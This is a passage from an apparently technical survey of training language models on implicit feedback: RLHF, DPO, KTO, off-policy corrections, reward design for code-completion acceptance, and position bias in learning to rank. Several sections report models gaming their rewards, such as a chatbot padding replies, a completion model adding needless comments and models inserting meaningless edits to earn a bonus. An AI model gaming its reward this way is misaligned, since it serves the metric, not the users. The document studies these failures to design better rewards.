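RLHF also does not correct for which outputs the annotators saw. This is often reasonable for the reward model, because a comparison of two answers is informative even if the language model would rarely have written them. Similarly, a reward model fitted to the two-phrase log would learn the acceptance rates of 10% and 30% without any weights. Uneven data mainly make the reward model's predictions less accurate for rare outputs. As with the direct method, these errors carry over into the trained policy, and RLHF has no equivalent of the doubly robust correction to remove them.

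The usual remedy is to collect more judgments as the model changes. Ziegler and colleagues compared a summarizer whose reward model kept learning from new samples with one whose reward model had seen only the original model's outputs. For Reddit posts, annotators preferred the first summarizer's output 64% or 71% of the time (the paper gives both figures). For the simpler storytelling tasks, updating the reward model made no difference. The researchers found continuous collection difficult to run because a bug anywhere stopped everything and poor annotators went unnoticed for too long. They recommended working in repeated batches, each of which collects judgments, then trains the reward model, then trains the language model.

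### From chat rewards to InstructGPT

Some of the techniques in RLHF come from research on implicit feedback. For *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) put over 40 chatbots on a website and collected 14,232 pairs of user messages and replies. They calculated each reply's reward partly from how the user responded. The reward was higher if the user's next message was cheerful, was long or contained "ha", or if the conversation continued. It was also higher if the reply asked a question or resembled what the user had said.

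They trained new chatbots on this fixed log with *Q-learning*, which estimates the future reward of each possible next word and favours the word with the highest estimate. These estimates are noisy for words that rarely occur in the log, so choosing the highest one tends to select words whose reward is overestimated. Phrase C, which looked perfect after a single acceptance, had the same problem. To counter it, the researchers used a KL penalty instead of importance weights. The penalty discouraged the new chatbots from diverging from one that had learned from ordinary text.

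Without the penalty, the chatbot learned to ask a question in every turn and to fill every reply to the 30-token maximum, with phrases such as "where did you say to me?" It wrote plausible sentences and became more cheerful and polite when trained with the penalty. Mechanical Turk workers rated the bots on five seven-point scales. Ratings totalled between 14.0 and 14.7 out of 35 for the versions with a KL penalty, and between 10.6 and 11.9 for those without.

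These ratings are low even for the better bots. Users reacted to them more positively than to the chatbot they started from, but did not rate their quality higher. Jaques and colleagues concluded that their rewards missed part of what makes a good conversation. When they trained a separate bot on each reward, the one trained on the sentiment of users' messages had the highest total, 15.4. The bot trained on upvotes and downvotes scored lower, at 13.0, probably because people seldom voted even when asked.

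Ziegler and colleagues, whose paper appeared two months later, say they took their KL constraint from Jaques's work. They replaced the hand-made rewards with a reward model trained on annotators' choices. Ouyang and colleagues followed the method of Ziegler's study and a later one on summarization. They name Jaques's dialogue work among the influences on that research, along with Kreutzer's work on translation and Lawrence and Riezler's on semantic parsing.

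The papers record a link between counterfactual learning and RLHF through translation and semantic parsing, since the parsing study used deterministic propensity matching and self-normalisation. They don't record such a link for the 2017 keyboard study. Jaques and colleagues cite neither that study nor Swaminathan and Joachims's paper on counterfactual risk minimisation, though they do cite later work on off-policy learning that Swaminathan co-wrote. The resemblance between the keyboard study and RLHF is better explained by shared tools that predate both, such as importance sampling.

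### Learning from a fixed set of pairs

RLHF with PPO requires developers to run several large models at once and to keep generating text during training. Rafailov and colleagues showed that they can skip both the separate reward model and the sampling. Their method, *direct preference optimization* (DPO), solves the formula for the best policy for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{Z(x)\,\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

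$Z(x)$ would be very expensive to compute, since it is a sum over all possible answers. But it is the same for both answers in a pair, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards, so it cancels. The developers can therefore put the policy itself into the loss for a reward model. With $s(y) = \log[\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)]$ as shorthand, the loss for a pair is

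$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[s(y_w) - s(y_l)]\big)$$

In the keyboard example, the best policy raises B's probability from 0.2 to 0.65, which gives it an implied reward of 0.1 × log(0.65/0.2) = 0.12. A's probability falls from 0.8 to 0.35, so its implied reward is −0.08. The implied rewards differ by 0.20, as do the original rewards of 0.3 and 0.1.

According to Bradley-Terry, a difference of 0.2 means that annotators would choose B 55% of the time. If the data contain that proportion, DPO ends up at the same policy as RLHF. If every annotator chose B, the loss would keep falling as B approached a probability of 1, whatever the value of $\beta$. The KL penalty offers no protection in that case because no finite reward fits the data. (The example also shows that Bradley-Terry rewards and acceptance rates are on different scales, since a phrase that users accept three times as often would win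 barely more than half of its comparisons.)

DPO is a form of offline learning. It trains on a fixed set of comparisons, often of outputs from an earlier model, and gets no feedback on the new model's own answers. Like a log of user reactions, the data contain no information about answers that nobody saw. Yet DPO needs no propensities. If the reference model wrote the answers, the fraction $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in the loss equals an importance weight, but DPO uses its logarithm as a reward, not the fraction itself as a weight. Rafailov and colleagues do mention a "per-example importance weight", by which they mean that the loss gives more influence to pairs the model currently ranks wrongly.

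In experiments with models of up to six billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO on controlling sentiment, summarizing and answering single questions. But it still needs pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and a user who accepts one suggestion supplies only the preferred response.

### Learning from unpaired labels

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed a loss for data in which each output has a single label, desirable or undesirable. The name refers to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. If $s$ is the same log ratio as in DPO, the loss for one output is

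$$\begin{cases} \lambda_D\big[1 - \sigma(\beta(s - z_0))\big] & \text{if it is desirable} \\ \lambda_U\big[1 - \sigma(\beta(z_0 - s))\big] & \text{if it is undesirable} \end{cases}$$

The reference point $z_0$ estimates how far the model has moved from the reference model overall. In practice, one pairs prompts with answers to other prompts and averages their log ratios. Suppose the model now gives each word of an accepted six-word phrase twice the probability it had under the reference model. Then $s$ is log 64 = 4.2, and with $z_0 = 1$, $\beta = 0.1$ and $\lambda_D = 1$, the loss is 0.42, down from 0.50 at the start. If the model had made all kinds of text in the log more probable, $z_0$ would have risen too and the loss would have fallen less.

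When $s$ is far above or below $z_0$, the curve is nearly flat, so the output has little effect on training. This can protect the model from mislabelled data. For example, if the model assigns an extremely low probability to a phrase the user accepted, the user may have accepted it by accident. But the flat curve can also keep the model from learning good examples that are merely difficult.

User feedback is rarely balanced, and the factors $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ can compensate for this. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend setting them so that the desirable examples have between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of the undesirable ones. In the 2017 keyboard log, writers accepted at least one word from 2,099 suggestions and none from 27,859. With $\lambda_U = 1$, the rule gives a $\lambda_D$ between 13 and 20, but this rests on the doubtful assumption that every ignored suggestion was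 undesirable.

In one test, the researchers discarded 90% of the desirable examples, and a seven-billion-parameter model trained with KTO still beat one trained with DPO on the full data. In another, they kept only one answer per prompt, which removed 72% of the data. The resulting model beat the target answers in 63% of cases, compared with 60% for DPO, though the margins of error overlap. These results are encouraging for anyone with a log of accepted and rejected outputs. But the labels came from data sets of comparisons made by people who were asked to judge the text, and KTO does not correct for users who never respond.

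The same paper tests a simple baseline that is even closer to the keyboard study. Ethayarajh and colleagues ran PPO on a fixed data set, never updated the old policy, and gave preferred answers a reward of +1 and the others −1. This amounts to weighting logged outputs by clipped probability ratios, much as Arnold and colleagues did. The baseline matched DPO for every model except the largest, which had 30 billion parameters, but training was sensitive to its settings. The method resembles IPS only in form. It divides by the reference model's probability of each answer, but many of the answers came from people or other systems, so that probability is not the answer's propensity and the result does not estimate any policy's average reward.

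### Importance weights for stale samples

In ordinary PPO the samples are only a few updates old, so the weights stay near 1. That has changed as developers train models on longer tasks. Some answers take much longer to generate than others, especially when the model uses tools, and waiting for the slowest leaves chips idle. *Asynchronous* training avoids this wait by having one group of machines generate text while another updates the model. By the time the second group trains on an answer, the model may have changed many times.

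Developers have responded with methods similar to those statisticians use on logged data. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) lists several. For example, CISPO clips the weight of each token, and M2PO leaves out the tokens with the most extreme weights until the average squared weight in a batch falls below a threshold. VCPO makes smaller updates when the effective sample size is small.

Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *COPC*, argue that weighting the tokens is not enough. The weight corrects for how likely the new model is to write a given token, but the token's advantage depends on what the old model wrote after it. An early step in a proof may look bad only because the old model could not finish the proof. They therefore apply a second set of weights when calculating the advantages.

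They also show that when this second correction is clipped, the learner estimates the rewards of a policy somewhere between the old and the new, rather than those of the new policy. In the two-phrase keyboard example, the old policy shows B with probability 0.2 and the new one with probability 0.8, so the weights are 0.25 for A and 4 for B. Clipping the weights to between 0.8 and 1.2 makes them correspond to a policy that shows B with probability 0.27. Wider limits would bring this probability closer to 0.8 but would also increase the variance.

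The two corrections affect each other because a large token weight magnifies noise in the advantage, and the two corrections' errors can add up or cancel out. In experiments on competition mathematics, a strict limit on one correction and a looser limit on the other worked best. The finished method beat the best other asynchronous method by 2.0 points on mathematics and 2.8 on a search task. It still did well when samples were 64 updates old, and each training step was 1.7 times as fast as in ordinary PPO.

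All these methods need the probability that the old model gave each token, but large systems don't always keep it. *Missing Old Logits in Asynchronous Agentic RL* (2026) describes training runs in which the required version of the model is no longer available, so it is unclear which probabilities the ratio should compare. Clipping the ratio doesn't solve this problem, which also arises in counterfactual learning when an advertising company doesn't know its propensities.

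## Designing a reward for accepted and rejected completions

Before training on feedback, an engineer has to choose the reward for an accepted suggestion. For the 2017 keyboard, the reward was one point per accepted word. Makers of code editors have tried other measures, which favour different kinds of model. The table compares four hypothetical models over one programmer's afternoon. It assumes that each character the programmer keeps saves 0.2 seconds of typing and that looking at a suggestion takes half a second.

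| What the model suggests | Shown | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Characters accepted | Characters kept | Seconds saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole lines | 100 | 45 | 45% | 1,800 | 1,650 | 280 |
| Four characters at a time | 500 | 250 | 50% | 1,000 | 950 | −60 |
| Closing brackets only | 20 | 19 | 95% | 19 | 19 | −6 |
| Lines padded with comments | 100 | 25 | 25% | 3,000 | 800 | 110 |

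The model that suggests whole lines helps most, but it ranks first only in the last two columns. An engineer who counted acceptances would choose the model that suggests four characters at a time. The acceptance rate favours models that suggest closing brackets, and the number of characters accepted favours models that pad their suggestions.

### The cheapest way to score well

If the reward counts acceptances and does not penalize rejections, a model can increase it by suggesting constantly and splitting long suggestions into short ones. Acceptance rate does penalize rejections, but a model can increase it most easily by making suggestions only when the next few characters are obvious.

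Short suggestions do well on both measures because the first line of a function is more likely to be right than the whole function. *When to Show a Suggestion?* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a model trained to predict which suggestions programmers accept from GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. The researchers cut off correct solutions to 164 Python problems at every point and had the model rank the resulting pieces. When the prompt already contained a few lines of the solution, the top-ranked piece covered no more than a fifth of the solution for over 60 problems. For at least 40 problems, it was a single token. The ranking did not favor short pieces when the prompt contained only a description of the problem. The model was also trained only on suggestions that Copilot had shown, which may have been short.

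GitHub's *The road to better completions* (October 2025) explains that the company originally aimed for the highest possible acceptance rate with Copilot, which could favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also tracks how much of the accepted text users keep.

The acceptance rate can also change without any change to the model. Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova (2025), in *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions*, varied only the delay before an editor showed a suggestion. Over two months, professional developers accepted 4.9% of suggestions with no delay, 15.4% with a fixed delay and 18.6% with a delay that adapted to their recent reactions. Better timing is a real improvement, but the extra acceptances should not be credited to the text of the suggestions.

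Counting accepted words or characters in the reward shifts the advantage from short suggestions to long ones. An early version of GitHub's model, trained with reinforcement learning, wrote overly long completions with too many comments, and the engineers had to penalize unnecessary comments.

A stricter measure counts only accepted text that the user keeps. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) counts characters that the user accepted and had not reverted after 30 seconds, and again after five minutes. Such measures can give much lower acceptance rates. For Ansible Lightspeed, a completion service for automation scripts, *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (2024) reports an initial acceptance rate of 65.9% but a "strong" acceptance rate of 49.1%, which its designers consider closer to what users mean by accepting.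 The easiest way for a model to score well on these measures is to produce text that nobody bothers to delete, such as harmless comments or routine code. Users may also keep text that they would have typed just as quickly themselves.

JetBrains, another maker of code editors, uses the share of all written characters that came from completion as its main measure, according to *Full Line Code Completion* (2024). This share also rises when the system inserts longer code than necessary.

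Time saved is closest to what users want, but nobody can observe how long the same code would have taken without the suggestion. Even the time programmers spend checking a suggestion is hard to predict: Mozannar and colleagues' best model explained only 13% of its variance. A reward for time saved therefore relies on estimates, including a penalty for interrupting the programmer. If the engineer sets that penalty too low, the system earns the most reward by interrupting all the time.

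### Cursor's threshold

Cursor's Tab model can show a suggestion or show nothing. Jackson and colleagues illustrate its reward with a simple version, in which an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing 0. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing it is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The expected reward is positive only when $p$, the chance of acceptance, is above 25%. A suggestion with a 60% chance of acceptance is worth 0.35 on average. One with a 10% chance is worth −0.15, so the model does better by showing nothing in that case.

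The same works for any threshold $t$ between 0 and 1. With rewards of $1-t$ for acceptance, $-t$ for rejection and 0 for silence, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

$$p(1-t) - (1-p)t = p - t$$

A model that maximizes this reward makes a suggestion only when the probability of acceptance is greater than $t$. Doubling all three rewards would not change this threshold, because it depends only on the ratio of gain to loss. At a threshold of 25%, the reward for one acceptance offsets the penalty for three rejections.

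Over many suggestions, the total reward is the number accepted minus $t$ times the number shown, so each interruption subtracts $t$. The 2017 keyboard always showed three phrases and had no such penalty, which corresponds to $t = 0$.

The threshold determines when the model makes a suggestion, but not how long the suggestion is. In the table of imaginary models, the simple reward with $t = 0.25$ gives 20 points to the model that suggests whole lines (45 − 25) and 125 to the one that suggests four characters at a time (250 − 125). If the engineer multiplies gains and losses by the length of the suggestion, the threshold stays at 25% but the whole-line model scores higher, 800 to 500. Cursor's real reward accounts for length, as well as the possibility of jumping elsewhere in the code and making further suggestions.

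Cursor trains Tab with the policy gradient, so the model doesn't have to output a probability of acceptance. It only has to learn to make a suggestion when that probability exceeds the threshold. Each round of collecting new user reactions takes 1.5 to 2 hours and covers tens of millions of the more than 400 million requests Tab handles each day. But when the model makes no suggestion, users have nothing to accept or reject. If it wrongly stops making suggestions in some situation, training can correct the mistake only through the occasional suggestion the model still makes there at random.

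The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is relative, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and almost all of the gain came from showing fewer unwanted suggestions. For example, if users accepted 30 and rejected 70 of every 100 suggestions from the old model, the new model would show 79, of which they would accept about 30 and reject about 49.

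Results from GitHub for its next-edit model, which suggests changes near the cursor, follow a similar pattern. The company compared each 2025 release with the model then in use. The last column multiplies the first two changes, assuming that both are relative:

| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Suggestions hidden by users | Implied number accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | −17.5% | +29.7% |
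| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | −20.0% | 0.0% |
| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −25.6% | −4.5% |

Before the May release, the engineers made the model offer fewer suggestions because developers had complained of too many, though other developers wanted more. People differ in how much they mind being interrupted, so no single value of the threshold $t$ can suit everyone.

### Filtering suggestions

An older approach trains a second, smaller model to decide whether to show the language model's output, without changing the language model itself. In 2022, for the blog post *copilot internals*, the programmer Parth Thakkar read the source code of the Copilot extension. According to Jackson and colleagues, Thakkar found a logistic regression with 11 inputs, including the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. If its score was below 15%, Copilot showed nothing.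 Jackson and colleagues' best guess is that the score estimated the chance of acceptance. GitHub's *Smarter, more efficient coding* (2023) reported that more sophisticated filtering had raised the acceptance rate by a relative 6%.

Mozannar and colleagues worked out where such a cut-off should be if the goal is to save time. Showing a suggestion costs the time to check it, plus any time spent waiting for it. If the programmer accepts it, they then only have to edit it instead of writing the code themselves. The suggestion is not worth showing if the probability of acceptance is below

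$$P^* = \frac{\text{checking time} + \text{waiting time}}{\text{writing time after rejecting} - \text{editing time after accepting}}$$

If checking a suggestion takes 3 seconds, writing the code by hand 20 and editing the suggestion 8, with no waiting, the cut-off is 3/(20 − 8) = 25%, the same as in Cursor's example. The cut-off would be much lower for a suggestion that would take a minute to write by hand. Because the researchers could not estimate these times reliably, they used a fixed cut-off on the predicted chance of acceptance.

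The data came from two weeks of Python programming by 535 Copilot users at Microsoft, who saw 168,807 suggestions and accepted about a fifth. The filter has two stages. The first uses only the code and the session so far, and can block a suggestion before Copilot generates it, which saves computing. The second also uses the suggestion itself. On test data, the filter could hide 25.3% of the suggestions, and programmers had rejected 94.7% of those. Copilot would not have had to generate about half of the hidden suggestions.

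A more aggressive setting hid 52.9% of suggestions, of which programmers had rejected 91.3%. Mozannar and colleagues calculated that this would raise the acceptance rate from 22.5% to 45.6%. They expected this figure to be too high, and it is too high even on their own data. Out of every 100 suggestions, the filter hides 4.6 that programmers had accepted (52.9 × 0.087), but their formula removes 4.6% of the acceptances instead. Subtracting the full 4.6 leaves 17.9 acceptances among 47.1 suggestions, or 38%. The filter would therefore hide about a fifth of the suggestions that programmers had accepted.

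Better information about the programmer could improve predictions of acceptance more than a better model of the code. In an earlier study, 21 programmers labeled what they had been doing at each moment, such as thinking or checking documentation. Adding these labels raised the accuracy of predicted acceptances from 62% to 84%. An editor can't detect most of these states, so a reward based on acceptance includes a lot of variation unrelated to the suggestion.

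*Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on live JetBrains users. A filter trained on acceptances and rejections raised the acceptance rate by 33% to 48%, depending on the programming language, while the share of code that came from completion fell by 10% to 14%. These falls were not statistically significant, but each test group had only 62 to 151 users, and offline tests had predicted a fall. A larger test, with about 1,750 users per group, added a model that decides whether to request a completion at all. This model reduced the number of completions generated by 13.8% and raised the acceptance rate by 2.7%, but it also lowered the share of completed code by 2.4%, which was a statistically significant fall.

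Users also can't react to suggestions that a filter hides, so de Moor and colleagues have to switch existing filters off for some users to collect data for training new ones. They suggest that Cursor's approach could make separate filters unnecessary. A trained language model can replace a bad suggestion with a better one, which a filter can't do. But Jackson and colleagues compare their new model only with the previous one, so their results don't show that reinforcement learning works better than a filter would have.

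### Waiting for the next letter

Chitnis, Yang and Geramifard (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making for Inline Text Autocomplete*, compared reinforcement learning with a simple threshold directly. Their system suggests the rest of a word as someone types. For a suggestion of $\ell$ characters, the reward is

$$\begin{cases} (1-\alpha)\ell - \beta & \text{if the user accepts it} \\ -\alpha\ell - \beta & \text{if the user ignores it} \\ 0 & \text{if the system shows nothing} \end{cases}$$

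Here $\alpha$ is the time to read a character and $\beta$ the time to shift one's gaze, both as fractions of the time to write a character. When $\beta = 0$, this is Cursor's simple reward multiplied by length, with $t = \alpha$. A suggestion is worth showing when $p > \alpha + \beta/\ell$. The researchers initially set $\alpha$ to 0.077 and $\beta$ to 0.115, so the threshold is 19% for a one-character suggestion and 10% for a five-character one.

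This rule considers one suggestion at a time, but sometimes it is better to wait. Suppose someone has typed "th" and will write either "this" or "they", with equal probability. A system that considers only the immediate reward may suggest one of them now, while one that plans ahead may wait for the next letter, which shows which word it is. Applying the researchers' analysis to this example shows that the two systems behave differently only if $\alpha$ lies between about 0.30 and 0.44. If reading takes less effort than this, a wrong guess is too minor to be worth avoiding, and if it takes more, both systems wait.

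In simulations, the user accepted every correct suggestion and made no typing errors. The best of three reinforcement learning methods earned an average reward of 9.37, against 9.27 for a fixed threshold of 30%, a difference within the margin of error. PPO saved the most characters but earned less because it made more wrong suggestions. With $\alpha$ raised to 0.4, planning ahead did increase PPO's reward, from 2.65 to 3.14, but the fixed threshold still did better. PPO was at a disadvantage because, unlike the threshold rule, it did not receive the language model's probabilities.

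The researchers then measured how much suggestions delay typing by having nine people type 42 sentences with and without them. A correct suggestion delayed the next keystroke by about 9 milliseconds and a wrong one by about 50, regardless of length. With these delays in the reward, the best threshold was zero, meaning the system should always suggest something. Yet earlier research had found that people don't want constant suggestions, and that they often like suggestions that slow them down. Typing speed evidently leaves out much of what people care about, and a more accurate estimate of time saved would not fix that.

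### Grading without a live user

User reactions are slow to collect and exist only for suggestions someone has seen. GitHub therefore uses a large language model to grade its next-edit model's suggestions during training, and adjusts the grader using user reactions. For the 2026 Copilot model, the grader passed or failed each suggestion, which set the reward to 1 or 0. Over 24 rounds, engineers had an AI agent compare these grades with users' recorded reactions and rewrite the grader's instructions. This reduced the number of suggestions the grader wrongly failed by 8.4% and the number it wrongly passed by 1.1%, measured on the same examples that guided the rewriting.

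The grader can judge any suggestion, but a poorly chosen bonus can still distort the reward. When the engineers added a small bonus for responses with several edits, models began to add meaningless edits, such as trivial comments. The engineers dropped the bonus and left the judgment to the grader.

When the finished model replaced the two older ones in a live test, the number of accepted suggestions didn't change significantly (+2.9%). But users dismissed 12% more suggestions, and the number of accepted characters they still kept after 30 seconds fell by 13%. Tracking only acceptances would have missed the problem. Four changes to how the editor requested and displayed suggestions, with the same model, reduced the loss of kept characters to 3%, which was not statistically significant. One of those changes, which stopped the editor from showing an ignored suggestion again in a different form,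 reduced dismissals by 22% on its own. Users react to the model and the editor together, so a reward based on their reactions can penalize the model for a fault in the display.

A reward can also compare a suggestion with what the user did next. *Building Long-Distance Next Edit Suggestions* (Duvvur, Mittal and Simmonds, 2026) describes a Copilot model that predicts where in a file a programmer will make the next change. Its first version increased the amount of code written with next-edit suggestions by 23%, but users rejected distant suggestions more often than nearby ones. The team then rewarded predictions close to where the cursor went and penalized unnecessary jumps. This further increased the amount of code written with these suggestions and reduced rejections.

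Because the log contains the cursor's actual path, engineers can use this reward to score any prediction, including ones no user saw. That removes the bandit problem but brings back a limitation of training a model to predict what users do, because the model gets no reward for proposing a better place to edit than the one the programmer chose. Most academic work on code completion has the same limitation, since the rewards that *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) surveys for this task compare the output with existing code.

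### Learning from edits

A user who accepts a draft and then edits it provides a correction as well as an acceptance. Companies have begun to collect this information on a large scale. According to Tech Newsday's *GitHub Copilot to train on user data by default*, GitHub gave eligible users until April 24, 2026 to opt out of training on data that includes their edits, acceptances and rejections.

*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways developers can use an edit. Suppose a model opens an email with "Dear Sir or Madam" and the user changes this to "Hi Ana". The developers can train the model to imitate the edited email. They can apply DPO to the two versions, with the edited one preferred. Or they can count the changes and use the negative of that count as the reward.

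Imitation works best when users make all the changes they want. Misra and colleagues prove that if a user turns any draft into the ideal one with probability at least $\gamma$, editing reduces the texts' distance from the ideal distribution by at least a fraction $\gamma$. If users fix only the worst faults, a model that imitates their edited texts learns to reproduce the remaining faults. By contrast, a preference pair requires only that the edited version be better than the draft.

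They tested this on summaries and emails, with a language model playing the user. The simulated user had hidden preferences about style, which depended on the kind of source text. A thorough user edited drafts to satisfy all of them, and a partial user only some. The researchers collected 20,000 edited summaries and 10,000 edited emails from each kind of user, trained an eight-billion-parameter model on them, and tested it on 200 new tasks with a thorough user. The table gives the average number of changes per token of the draft, so lower is better:

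| Training | Summaries, thorough user | Summaries, partial user | Emails, thorough user | Emails, partial user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitating the edited text | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO on draft and edited text | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both at once | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among the three during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

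Imitation improved summaries a lot when the data came from thorough users and hardly at all when it came from partial ones, as the theory predicts. In one case, DPO alone produced worse summaries than no training. Combining the two losses gave the best summaries but did little for emails when the data came from partial users. The last method keeps all three trained models and learns from the edits which one to use. It was never the best, but it avoided the worst results. Its largest shortfall was 0.159, nearly the same as the combined loss's 0.161. Misra and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning on the edit cost because it was difficult to implement.

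Unlike these simulated users, a real user may give up on a draft and close the window without editing it. The draft then gets a perfect score unless the software records that the user abandoned it. Dividing the number of changes by the draft's length also lets a model improve its score by adding harmless sentences that the user leaves alone.

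## Biases in implicit feedback and how far they can be corrected

Whether someone accepts, copies or ignores a text depends not only on the text but also on where it appeared, whether the person looked at it, who they are and what they were doing. A model trained on raw reactions learns these other influences as if they were preferences. An abandoned draft that gets a perfect score is one example of this problem. Inverse propensity scoring, as used so far, corrects for the system's choice of what to show, but not for these influences on the user.

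### Position on the screen

Buschek, Zürn and Eiband (2021), in *The Impact of Multiple Parallel Phrase Suggestions on Email Input*, had 156 people write four short emails each, with zero, one, three or six suggestions in a list at the cursor. The suggestions were up to four words long and came from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that the researchers had trained further on business emails. The table gives the share of suggestions that people selected at each place in the list:

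| Place in the list | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three suggestions | 7.3% | 5.6% | 4.0% | | | |
| Six suggestions | 5.8% | 4.1% | 2.8% | 2.2% | 1.6% | 1.6% |

In a list of six suggestions, people chose the top one 3.6 times as often as the bottom one. Position alone probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the system listed suggestions in order of likelihood, so those at the top may have been better. The top one was also easier to select, since the tab key inserted it and the others took arrow keys or the mouse.

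People were also less likely to accept a suggestion when it appeared with others. They accepted about 10% of suggestions shown alone, compared with 7.3% of those at the top of a list of three and 5.8% of those at the top of a list of six. Training on these acceptances without correction will teach the new model to favour whatever the old one ranked first.

### Silence

*Simulating Word Suggestion Usage in Mobile Typing to Guide Intelligent Text Entry* (2026) notes that checking a suggestion on a phone means looking away from the keyboard or the text, and people don't always do it. In the email study, the list appeared a quarter of a second after the last keypress and disappeared if the writer kept typing. People took 2.4 seconds on average to accept a lone suggestion, so a steady typist could dismiss many lists without reading any. Buschek and colleagues could not tell which dismissed lists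 people had looked at, and suggest using eye tracking to find out.

Al Awad and colleagues' test of delays in a code editor gives a rough idea of the scale. If the fixed delay lost no acceptances, it removed about two-thirds of the displays (1 − 4.9/15.4 = 0.68), presumably ones that programmers would have ignored as they kept typing.

People can also read a text, like it and do nothing. In the email study, 22% of participants said unprompted that the suggestions had inspired them, but when a writer takes an idea and words it differently, the log records only a dismissal. Web searches also often end without a click. In *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024) found no clicks in 53% of sessions in logs from the Chinese search engine Baidu. Some of those searches failed, but in others the summaries on the results page presumably answered the question.

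### People and tasks

Participants in the email study accepted between 0 and 65 suggestions per email, averaging 8.4. Non-native speakers of English made up 60% of the participants but accounted for about 69% of the suggested words in the finished emails. A model trained on this log would be weighted towards the phrases they chose. It is unclear how far that is a bias, because non-native speakers may have found the suggestions more useful or bad ones harder to spot.

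Users also react more often in some tasks than in others. Wang and colleagues contrast factual answers with conversational ones, but don't measure whether users copy one kind more often. The closest measurement comes from Mozannar and colleagues, who found that programmers' acceptances were much easier to predict with labels of what the programmers were doing at the time.

### Correcting for attention

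Researchers on web search worked on these problems before chatbots were common, in a field called *unbiased learning to rank*. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, assume that a user clicks on a result only after examining it and finding it relevant. If $e_k$ is the probability that a user examines position $k$, then

$$P(\text{click}) = e_k \times P(\text{relevant})$$

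The propensity $e_k$ is the probability that a user looks at the result in position $k$, not the probability that the system chooses a particular output. The correction divides each click by $e_k$. Suppose 100 users would all find the tenth result relevant, but only one in ten looks that far down. The log then has ten clicks, and dividing each by 0.1 brings the total back to 100.

The method then looks for the ranking that minimizes

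$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{clicks}} \frac{\text{rank of the clicked result in the new ranking}}{e_k}$$

where $n$ is the number of searches. A relevant result enters this sum with probability $e_k$ and a weight of $1/e_k$, so on average it counts once. Irrelevant results don't belong in the sum at all, which means the engineer never has to decide whether a result without a click was bad or merely unseen. The system can also be deterministic, because the necessary randomness comes from users' attention.

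The method can still find the best ranking despite mistaken clicks if users click more readily on relevant results and make mistakes at the same rate in every position. But people tend to trust the results at the top, so the rate of mistakes may vary with position. *Reaching the End of Unbiasedness* (2022) proves that corrections of this general kind can be unbiased only if the probability of a click is a straight-line function of relevance. No existing method is unbiased for every plausible way of clicking.

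### Small random swaps

To measure $e_k$, Joachims and colleagues occasionally swap two results before showing the page, so the same result appears sometimes in first place and sometimes in, say, third. Its relevance is the same in both places, so its click rate in third place divided by its click rate in first equals $e_3/e_1$. These ratios are enough, since multiplying every $e_k$ by the same number does not change which ranking is best.

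Swapping the order of suggestions in the email study could have separated the effect of position from that of quality. Suppose the top suggestion in a list of three, which people selected 7.3% of the time, were selected 5.8% of the time when shown third. Moving it to third place would then reduce selections to 80% of their level at the top. The suggestions actually shown third were selected only 4.0% of the time, or 55% of the top suggestion's rate. Since 0.55/0.80 = 0.69, the model's third choices would be about 69% as appealing as its first.

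Joachims and colleagues tried this on a live search engine for scientific articles. For a week they swapped the top result with one chosen at random from the first 21. They found that users were about 12% as likely to examine a result in the least-examined position as one in first place. They then trained two rankers, one corrected and one uncorrected, on about 7,200 ordinary clicks collected over three weeks, and compared them by mixing their results in one list. The corrected ranker got more clicks on 95 queries and fewer on 60, and the two tied on 102.

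In their simulations, extra data hardly improved the uncorrected ranker, because the bias remained. But with very few clicks, the corrected ranker did worse than the uncorrected one, because large weights made it noisy. Overestimating small examination probabilities did little harm, but underestimating them could do a lot.

Swapping results puts some worse ones at the top. *Consistent Position Bias Estimation without Online Interventions for Learning-to-Rank* (2018) avoids swaps by estimating position effects from existing logs. Such methods rely on cases where different versions of a ranker happened to put the same result in different positions.

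### A larger test on Baidu

The Baidu study is less encouraging. Hager and colleagues estimated the position effect in four ways and found a strong one each time. They then trained language models from scratch to rank results, with and without a correction, and scored the rankings against experts' judgments of relevance. Higher scores are better, and a random order gets about 6.7:

| Correction | Trained on single results | Trained on whole lists |
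|---|---|---|
| None | 7.25 | 8.48 |
| Clicks weighted by examination probability | 6.30 | 7.45 |
| Position effect learned during training | 7.46 | 7.80 |

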